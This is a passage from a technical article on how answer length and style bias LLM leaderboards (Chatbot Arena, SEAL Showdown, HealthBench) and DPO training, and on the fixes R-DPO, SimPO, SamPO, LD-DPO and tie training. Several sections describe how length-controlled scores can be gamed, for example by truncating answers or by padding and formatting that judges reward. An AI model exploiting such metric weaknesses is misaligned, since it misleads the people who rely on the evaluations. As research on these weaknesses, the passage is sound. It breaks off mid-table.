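Chatbot Arena's rankings also needed correcting. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang attributed much of this to style in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

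Arena's ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry regression in which each model has one coefficient, its strength. They added four features of the answers: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. With $\beta$ for a model's strength, the regression becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

Each $z$ compares the two answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ estimates how strongly voters respond to that feature. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined total, apart from a rescaling that makes the coefficients comparable. Before rescaling, $z$ is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The style-controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ values.

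AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas Arena estimates one set of style coefficients for all models. Arena's coefficients measure how voters respond to length in general, so a single model with an unusual style has little effect on them.

Length had a much larger coefficient than any of the three formatting features. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of lists and headers.

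With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place with the latest version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B reached third.

### Emojis and tone

Newer models on Chatbot Arena then seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Arena, the group behind the ranking, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was instructed to ignore what the user had written.

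Tone mattered even when the regression did not include formatting features. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. After the new correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

The adjustment for tone is harder to defend than the one for length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". An answer that holds back on such a prompt fails to follow the instruction. A regression given only the answer's tone cannot distinguish harshness the user asked for from needless harshness, so it attributes part of the model's success to style.

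Users may also value a cheerful tone. If Lambert is right that making a model more fun to talk to improves it, the correction removes a real gain.

### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

Scale AI, a data-labeling company, built a similar ranking from conversations in its chat application. Occasionally, the application asks a user to compare the current model's next answer with one from another model, without showing which is which. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a strong relation between length and winning. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Ties probably account for most of the remaining 13%.

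Scale AI's regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time. It also has a term for any advantage a model gets from already being part of the conversation. The table shows how several models' ranks changed under each control separately and under all three together. Models can share a rank because a model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it.

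| Model | No style control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models often wrote long answers and lost several places when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places under the Markdown control. Its API often returned plain text, which looked bare in an app that displays formatting. o3 lost those four places when Scale AI applied all three controls together.

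Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. Reasoning before answering could be one such difference. Models that do this are slower, and in head-to-head comparisons between versions of Claude, the thinking version did better on difficult prompts. If reasoning causes both the wait and the better answer, controlling for loading time removes some of a real quality advantage from the ranking. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking fell from second to seventh place under that control.

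### A charge for each character

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, a grader checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that conversation, instead of comparing pairs of answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers may be better when they add useful information, but that they also have more chances to meet the criteria. An answer can therefore score higher by covering everything the rubric might contain, even if a doctor or patient would find it too long.

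OpenAI now corrects for this with a fixed price per character instead of a regression. The method comes from HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians' questions. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean internet company, gives the formula as

$$s_{\mathrm{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the answer's rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is its length in characters, not counting any private reasoning, and $c$ is the price. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the price for every 500 characters above 2,000 is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions. Shorter answers earn points at the same rate. An answer of 3,000 characters thus loses 2.9 points on the first test and 7.8 on the second, and an answer of 1,000 characters gains as many.

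OpenAI reports both scores, with the average length in characters:

| Model | Professional: raw | length | adjusted | Hard: raw | length | adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 | 31.1 | 1,751 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 |

The adjustment makes progress between these models look larger. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-6 Astra's answers are a quarter shorter than GPT-5.5's, and its lead grows from 0.4 points to 5.1 after the adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and higher after it.

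For other models, the adjustment removes much of the apparent gain. NAVER trained KMed-31B, a medical model, from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Part of the training used rubrics as the reward, and nothing in it explicitly limited length. NAVER reports these results, for models answering without a reasoning step:

| Model | Professional: raw | adjusted | Hard: raw | adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 37.92 | 34.17 | 22.95 | 18.50 |
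| KMed-31B | 50.20 | 43.10 | 41.87 | 25.25 |
| *Gain from training* | *12.28* | *8.93* | *18.92* | *6.75* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 38.59 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 38.29 | 31.97 |

KMed-31B has the highest raw score of the four on HealthBench Hard, but falls behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 after the adjustment. About 36% of its gain from training remains on HealthBench Hard and 73% on HealthBench Professional. The adjustment also reverses the order of the two proprietary models on HealthBench Professional. Claude Opus 5's deduction implies that its answers average almost 5,500 characters, compared with about 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

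These shares depend heavily on the size of the length penalty. The deductions imply that KMed-31B's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters and Gemma's about 2,600. If HealthBench Hard used the lower penalty from HealthBench Professional, about 76% of the gain would remain instead of 36%. The 36% figure therefore means that the extra text was worth less than the points OpenAI deducts for it, or at least that the added points came with many more characters. It doesn't mean that 64% of what KMed-31B learned was padding.

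NAVER also tried a prompt that tells a model to look for missing information and mistaken premises in the user's request. All four models tested on HealthBench Professional scored higher with this prompt, both before and after the adjustment.

A length-adjusted score is hard to interpret without the raw score and response length. Vellum, a software company, lists length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's lower score could come from worse answers or from longer ones.

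### When the extra length is useful

All of these methods can penalize a model for being more helpful. If one model lists five possible causes of a symptom and another lists three, the first answer will be longer because it is more complete. Setting the length term to zero can remove some of the advantage from completeness along with any advantage from padding.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length of the response, which in turn affects the verdict. Their controlled score leaves out any effect that passes through length, and they accept this as part of the method. They call comparison at equal length a simplifying assumption. They defend it by arguing that people use such rankings to compare models, not prompts, and that a score that changes substantially when the prompt asks for more detail is a poor guide to which model is better.

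This is a good argument when users can easily ask for more or less detail, but it is weaker when they don't know what is missing. Someone who asks about a headache won't know to ask about the two causes that the shorter answer left out.

It therefore makes sense to look at both scores. The raw score keeps all the credit that voters or judges gave for length, and the controlled score removes it. If some of that credit was deserved, the best estimate lies between the two. Li and colleagues likewise present style control as a way to separate the effects of style and content, and they don't claim that style is worthless.

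However, the two scores bracket the truth only if the regression has measured the effect of length correctly.

### What votes alone cannot separate

A regression on votes or verdicts can attribute to length the effect of anything that tends to accompany it. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that explains its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. Suppose accuracy adds 0.3 to the sum inside the regression and length adds 0.1. Without a measure of accuracy, the regression may attribute the whole 0.4 to length, and holding length fixed will then remove the reward for accuracy too.

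The correction can also remove too little of the effect of length. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its long answers will often lose for reasons unrelated to their length, and the regression will underestimate how much voters like long answers. This is a realistic concern for models trained with GRPO, whose wrong answers tend to grow longer than their correct ones.

AlpacaEval's instruction term accounts for some questions being harder than others. Neither that term nor more votes can account for a model writing one unusually thorough answer.

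An experiment that changes length deliberately is more informative. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length and Markdown. The study in which lawyers judged the same excellent documents against longer rivals instead of shorter ones comes close, but the longer rivals were new texts and may have differed in other ways. A well-run trial would show how strong people's preference for length is, but not how much of it is justified.

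### Agreement with Arena as a test

The main evidence that length control makes AlpacaEval more accurate is that the controlled rankings agree more closely with Chatbot Arena's. But Arena's voters also tend to favor longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that voters may focus on surface features at the expense of qualities such as factual accuracy. They treat Arena as a "silver standard" because it was the largest public source of human judgments.

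Removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval's ranking brought it closer to Arena's, even though Arena's still included that effect. A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the judge adds an amount $j$ to a model's score for writing long answers, and Arena's voters add a smaller amount $v$. The raw AlpacaEval score is then too high by $j - v$ relative to Arena's, and the controlled score is too low by $v$, so the controlled score is closer whenever $j$ is more than twice $v$. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the GPT-4 Turbo judge favored length much more strongly than people did, but it doesn't show that length should earn no reward at all.

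The same test could fail with a newer judge. Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored longer answers only slightly more than people did. If a judge and Arena's voters respond to length almost equally, removing the effect from only the judge's verdicts will make the two rankings agree less, but this would not change whether length control is justified.

A correlation across many models is also weak evidence that a measure can detect small differences. AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from early 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4 Turbo, and most reasonable measures would rank those in roughly the right order. Researchers who evaluate preference training usually compare two versions of the same model, which is a much harder test. Checking the controlled scores against expert ratings or tasks with verifiable answers would be more convincing than another comparison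 with Arena.

### Controlled scores as training targets

Developers who once gained by making answers longer can also train for the controlled score. Dubois and colleagues tested one way to game it by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost, but a simple regression attributes those losses to length and so predicts an excellent result for them at the baseline's length. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

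A small penalty on the size of the length coefficient reduced the problem by making the regression attribute poor results to the model's weakness before length. The doctored answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw score. The penalty barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

They also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The other, a length-balanced win rate, averages two win rates: one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline, and one for instructions where it wrote less.

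| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation across the three length prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-controlled rate did best on the first two tests, but the rate divided by a function of length was harder to game. The balanced rate was very easy to game, because a few good long answers can make up half the score.

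Developers are more likely to gain through features that the regression leaves out than by submitting answers cut to a few characters, which users would notice. AlpacaEval's adjustment does not cover formatting or tone, and the judge may reward both. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a deliberately biased reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose along with the use of bold text. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers can add such features to the regression, and Arena did so with formatting and later with emojis and tone. But researchers must first identify a feature, and by then models may already have benefited from it for months.

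HealthBench's adjustment creates a different incentive because it rewards brevity below 2,000 characters. Under its formula, an almost empty answer that meets none of the criteria, whether they add or deduct points, would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, compared with Gemma-4-31B-IT's adjusted score of 18.5. A real one-word answer would probably score lower, since it might meet some criteria that deduct points. Still, a model that left out a useful warning could gain more points for brevity than it lost on the rubric.

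OpenAI does not mention the length penalty in the models' prompts, so a model cannot adjust its answers to it during the test, but a developer can still train the model to write shorter ones. The average answer on HealthBench Hard fell from 2,289 characters with GPT-5.5 to 1,697 with GPT-6 Astra, short enough to earn a bonus. Astra's raw score was no lower, so these averages show no sign that the shorter answers left out much that earns points under the rubrics.

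## Length in direct preference optimization

Answers get longer under direct preference optimization (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model that could overvalue length. One likely reason is that DPO's loss sums a score over every token of an answer. In 2024, several groups proposed changes to the loss to limit this effect.

### The reward inside the policy

The loss comes from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives

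$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model (usually the SFT model), and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If the rater chose answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$, the loss on the pair is

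$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, a score that the policy assigns to an answer by making it more or less likely than the starting model did. Training widens the gap between the chosen answer's implicit reward and the rejected one's.

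A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has made every token in two answers 2% more likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of about 0.2, and one of 400 tokens has about 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap, which comes entirely from length, corresponds to raters preferring the longer answer about 65% of the time.

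Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute part of the growth in length to this sum. They argue that it overstates how good the chosen answer is when that answer is longer than the rejected one, and understates it when the chosen answer is shorter. The sum gives length a large effect, but it doesn't inherently favor long answers. If training makes tokens less likely, each additional token lowers the implicit reward.

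### Answers twice as long

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a weaker KL penalty made them even longer.

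To find out why, they computed the implicit reward for answers from the datasets and for answers that the trained policies wrote. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' answers. They concluded that the policy drifts toward lengths that the data barely cover, where the implicit reward rises with length for no good reason. A separate reward model can fail in the same way.

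Some of that correlation is expected, though. A policy tends to pick tokens that it has made more likely than the starting model did, so each token in its own answers adds a little to the implicit reward on average, and longer answers tend to have higher totals. The correlation would probably appear even if training had taught the policy nothing about length, so the doubling of answer length is stronger evidence.

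### R-DPO: a price per token

Park and colleagues' fix, R-DPO, starts by subtracting a charge of $\alpha$ for each token from the quantity that the policy maximizes. The ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward as before now leaves an extra term, with a plus sign:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

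Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the new loss, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards in ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The length term has a plus sign, even though the aim is to discourage length, because the expression in parentheses has to predict the rater's choice. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already predicts part of that choice, which leaves less for the policy to learn.

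The size of the update on a pair is proportional to the weight $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the expression in parentheses. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero, and DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, $z$ is 0.5 and the weight falls to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. If the length term had the opposite sign, these two weights would be swapped, and training would favor long answers even more than DPO does.

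The per-token penalty is the same for every prompt, so it can be too high for some prompts and too low for others. At $\alpha=0.01$, an additional 50 tokens add a penalty of 0.5, which offsets the preference when raters choose the longer answer in 62% of comparisons. If they choose it only 56% of the time, the ideal policy will favor the shorter answer. Whether that is an overcorrection depends on why the raters preferred the longer one.

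Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the data. With the KL penalty held fixed, adding a length penalty made answers much shorter but did not significantly change the win rate, which rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. The large gains, of close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, came from comparing a policy that had a weak KL penalty and a length penalty with one that wrote equally short answers but had a strong KL penalty and no length penalty.

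The larger figures therefore show that a length penalty is a better way to keep answers short than a strong KL penalty, which also blocks useful changes. They aren't evidence that R-DPO beats DPO by 20%. Still, R-DPO matches DPO's win rate with much shorter answers, which is a good result because GPT-4 tends to favor long ones.

In a longer run on the dialogue data, answers under ordinary DPO nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising over two epochs. The final model won more often than the DPO model, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence from the starting model. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features. The experiments used only one small model, and GPT-4 was the only judge.

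### SimPO: the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took a different approach and dropped the starting model from the loss. What is left of the implicit reward is then the log-probability of the answer, which is lower for longer answers because every token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If each token has a log-probability of −1, an answer of 100 tokens gets −100 and one of 200 tokens gets −200. A policy that has to score a longer chosen answer higher must inflate the probabilities of its tokens. SimPO avoids this by using the average per token:

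$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The margin $\gamma$, between 0.3 and 1.6 in their runs, asks for the chosen answer to score higher by at least that amount.

They trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning, while the "Instruct" ones were finished assistants from the developers. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in all four cases. For the two Mistral models, they also removed one part of the method at a time:

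| Training | Base: raw | controlled | Instruct: raw | controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 20.8% | 21.5% | 34.8% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without averaging | 13.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without margin | 14.3% | 16.8% | 34.2% | 30.9% |

Without averaging, SimPO's policy produced long, repetitive text and its controlled win rate fell below DPO's. This shows that SimPO needs the averaging, but it doesn't show that DPO would gain as much from it. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that SimPO differs from DPO in three ways: it uses averaging, adds a margin and omits the starting model. In DPO, the starting model already partly corrects for length, since it also gives long answers low probabilities. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full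 SimPO.

Despite the weaker correlation, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's for three of the four models, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval, and slightly shorter for Llama-3-Instruct. Averaging may contribute to the extra length because it discourages each token of a long rejected answer less strongly. The same weakness lets wrong answers grow longer under GRPO. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO barely exploits length, on the grounds that its length-controlled win rate is consistently above its raw one. In their results, this holds for three of the four models but not for Mistral-Instruct.

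The best SimPO model started from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked first among models with under 10 billion parameters. Its answers also became 17% longer, which may have helped it with Chatbot Arena's human voters. The training labels came from ArmoRM, which strongly favored bold text in the removal test by Zhang and colleagues, so formatting may have helped too.

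SimPO can also make answers far too short. Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, and the answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 under DPO. In one case, the preferred reply was "I'll give you the links" and the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" Although GPT-4 usually favors long answers, it preferred the SimPO answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO won only 33% of the time, and some of its summaries were so terse that they were ungrammatical.

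### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues keep DPO's sum but take it over the same number of tokens in both answers. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, their method, SamPO, picks 100 of the 400 at random:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)$$

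$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions. Averaging over tokens also removes the effect of length, but it did slightly worse in their tests, perhaps because it smooths out differences between tokens.

To test whether the loss itself was at fault, they took two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, on each subset and on the full data. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. The SFT model scored 49.7.

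| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed when trained only on pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, and its instruction-following score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. The collapse alone doesn't prove that the loss is biased toward length, since a model trained only on such pairs would be expected to learn brevity. SamPO's results are better evidence of the bias, because it did not collapse on the same pairs. But SamPO's average score on them was no higher than the SFT model's, so it avoided the collapse without learning much that these benchmarks measure.

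SamPO can make answers shorter or longer than DPO does. On the dialogue data, it cut the average length from 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate from 74% to 83%. On the Reddit summaries, it increased the average length from 54 tokens to 70 and raised the win rate from 61% to 66%.

Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which is rare in this literature. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference pairs, and 30 annotators marked its answers to difficult prompts as acceptable or incorrect.

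| Training | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 81.3% | 69.5% | 59.1% |
| DPO | 85.3% | 73.3% | 57.4% |
| SamPO | 87.5% | 83.6% | 63.6% |

The ten-point lead over DPO on reasoning is hard to attribute to style, because those questions have right and wrong answers. It is also surprisingly large for such a small change to the loss, and the paper gives no answer lengths for this test.

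### LD-DPO: discounting the excess

LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If that length is $m$, the policy's log-probability for an answer in the loss becomes

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

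The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\lambda$, but this is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in R-DPO's length penalty. At $\lambda=1$ the method is ordinary DPO, and at $\lambda=0$ it uses only the first $m$ tokens. The discount depends only on position, so it discounts a useful warning at the end of a long answer as much as a repeated sentence in the same place.

Their theoretical argument for the method is weaker than their experiments. They show that DPO's loss is more sensitive to the probability of the chosen answer when that probability is small, as it is for long answers. But training changes the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on an answer's probability shrinks in proportion to that probability. The two factors cancel, leaving the sum over tokens that Lu and colleagues had already identified.

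LD-DPO was tested on base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, all trained on UltraFeedback. It had the highest length-controlled win rate in all six cases, and its answers were about 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. However, the comparison is biased toward LD-DPO, because it was tried with ten values of $\lambda$ while each rival method was given a single setting.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$ and declined below that, so the text past the shorter answer's length contained something worth learning. The best value was 0.3 for the Llama-2 chat model and 0.6 for the Qwen2 one. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models are less easily misled by length, which is plausible but rests on three model families. A single $\lambda$ also applies the same length adjustment whether or not a prompt needs a long answer. Response-conditioned DPO,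 which trains on explicit length instructions, is one attempt to account for that difference.

In another experiment, discounting only the chosen answers shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's output by 41 tokens, discounting only the rejected ones shortened it by 42, and discounting both shortened it by 85. This contradicts part of their explanation, which is that verbosity comes mainly from long chosen answers, since making a rejected answer less likely need not change how much the policy writes.

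### Training on ties

All these methods change the loss. Tie training instead adds to the data pairs of equally good answers that differ in a feature that shouldn't matter. The short and padded egg answers would be such a pair.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out why DPO relies on such features in a simplified model. The policy scores each answer with a weighted sum of features, some of which determine its quality ("causal") while others merely accompany it ("spurious"). For small reward differences, they solved for the weights that DPO reaches with unlimited data. With one feature of each kind, say quality and length, the weight on length is

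$$\theta_{\mathrm{length}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{length}}-\rho\,\mu_{\mathrm{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}$$

Each $\mu$ is the average of the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's on that feature, with the differences scaled to have a mean square of 1. The average product of the length and quality differences, $\rho$, measures how closely length and quality go together.

Bias can therefore arise because chosen answers are longer on average, or because length is correlated with quality and so gets some of the weight that belongs to quality. These two effects can cancel. Suppose $\mu_{\mathrm{quality}}$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.4. If chosen answers are longer by 0.2, their better quality fully explains the difference, and length gets no weight. The policy learns to favor length if the difference is 0.3 and to avoid it if the difference is 0.1. More data of the same kind will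 not help, because these averages would not change.

Ties supply the missing information. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random, so over many ties the padded answer wins half the time. If the policy's implicit rewards for the two answers differ by $m$, the average loss is

$$\ell(m)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss averaged over both possible preference labels is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 in either direction. Training therefore shrinks the gap whichever answer the policy favors. Because the two answers are equally good, the update leaves the weight on quality unchanged. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, always added the unwanted feature to the losing answer, which can train a model to avoid lists instead of making it neutral toward them.

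Moya and colleagues proved that ties reduce the weight on spurious features in the simplified model. In tests with neural networks and language models, ties also reduced reliance on such features, without lowering accuracy on data like the training set.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues address how to choose the most useful ties in a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026). They note that the policy learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally. Their simplest rule is to train a model with DPO, compute its reward gap on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps.

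They tested the rule by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks. In one, the model recommended a hotel, and seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, tended to accompany the better choice. In the other, the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both patterns, so a model that relied on them would do badly. With 500 ties, the model chose the right hotel 92.1% of the time if the ties had the largest gaps and 74.6% if they were picked at random. For the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

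Neither task varies length, although both papers give length bias as a motivation. Ties are harder to make for length than for emojis, because someone must decide which words are padding. A reader commenting on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, argued that if developers can only judge which answers look equally good on careful inspection, the policy can still learn to exploit whatever that inspection misses. The person who replied agreed that tie training cannot go beyond the judgment used to make the ties, but said it can reduce reliance on cruder features. Length ties run into the problem that Ferrara and colleagues identified, because calling two answers a tie already assumes what the extra words are worth.

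### Which gains survive

Three of the 2024 papers report training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and running the same tests on it. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Paper | Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Mean length | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | None | 25.3% | 26.0% | 1,899 characters | 68.7 |
| | DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,837 characters | 49.8 |
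| | R-DPO | 37.8% | 41.1% | – | 43.9 |
| | SimPO | 40.5% | 44.7% | 1,825 characters | 50.7 |
| SamPO | None | 22.6% | 22.9% | 421 tokens | 75.1 |
| | DPO | 23.3% | 23.2% | 422 tokens | 75.6 |
| | R-DPO | 24.0% | 27.4% | 377 tokens | 76.1 |
| | SimPO | 26.8% | 31.3% | 375 tokens | 75.1 |
| | SamPO | 29.0% | 32.0% | 375 tokens | 76.6 |
| LD-DPO | None | – | 38.3% | 326 tokens | 82.6 |
| | DPO | – | 40.2% | 393 tokens | 82.7 |
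| | R-DPO | – | 41.1% | 318 tokens | 83.5 |
| | SimPO | – | 39.1% | 374 tokens | 83.2 |
| | SamPO | – | 40.8% | 368 tokens | 83.8 |
| | LD-DPO | – | 44.0% | 308 tokens | 83.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a paper. The untrained model's length-controlled win rate ranges from 22.9% to 38.3% across papers, and the LD-DPO paper used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. The training data also differed. Meng and colleagues had the model write new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, which may be why DPO helped so much more in their tests. Even the ranking of methods changes between papers. SimPO beat DPO by 4 points in its own paper and by 8 in the SamPO paper, but lost by 1 in the LD-DPO paper.

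Counting every model in the three papers, the table below shows how often each method beat DPO's length-controlled win rate.

| Method | Tests by its own developers | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|
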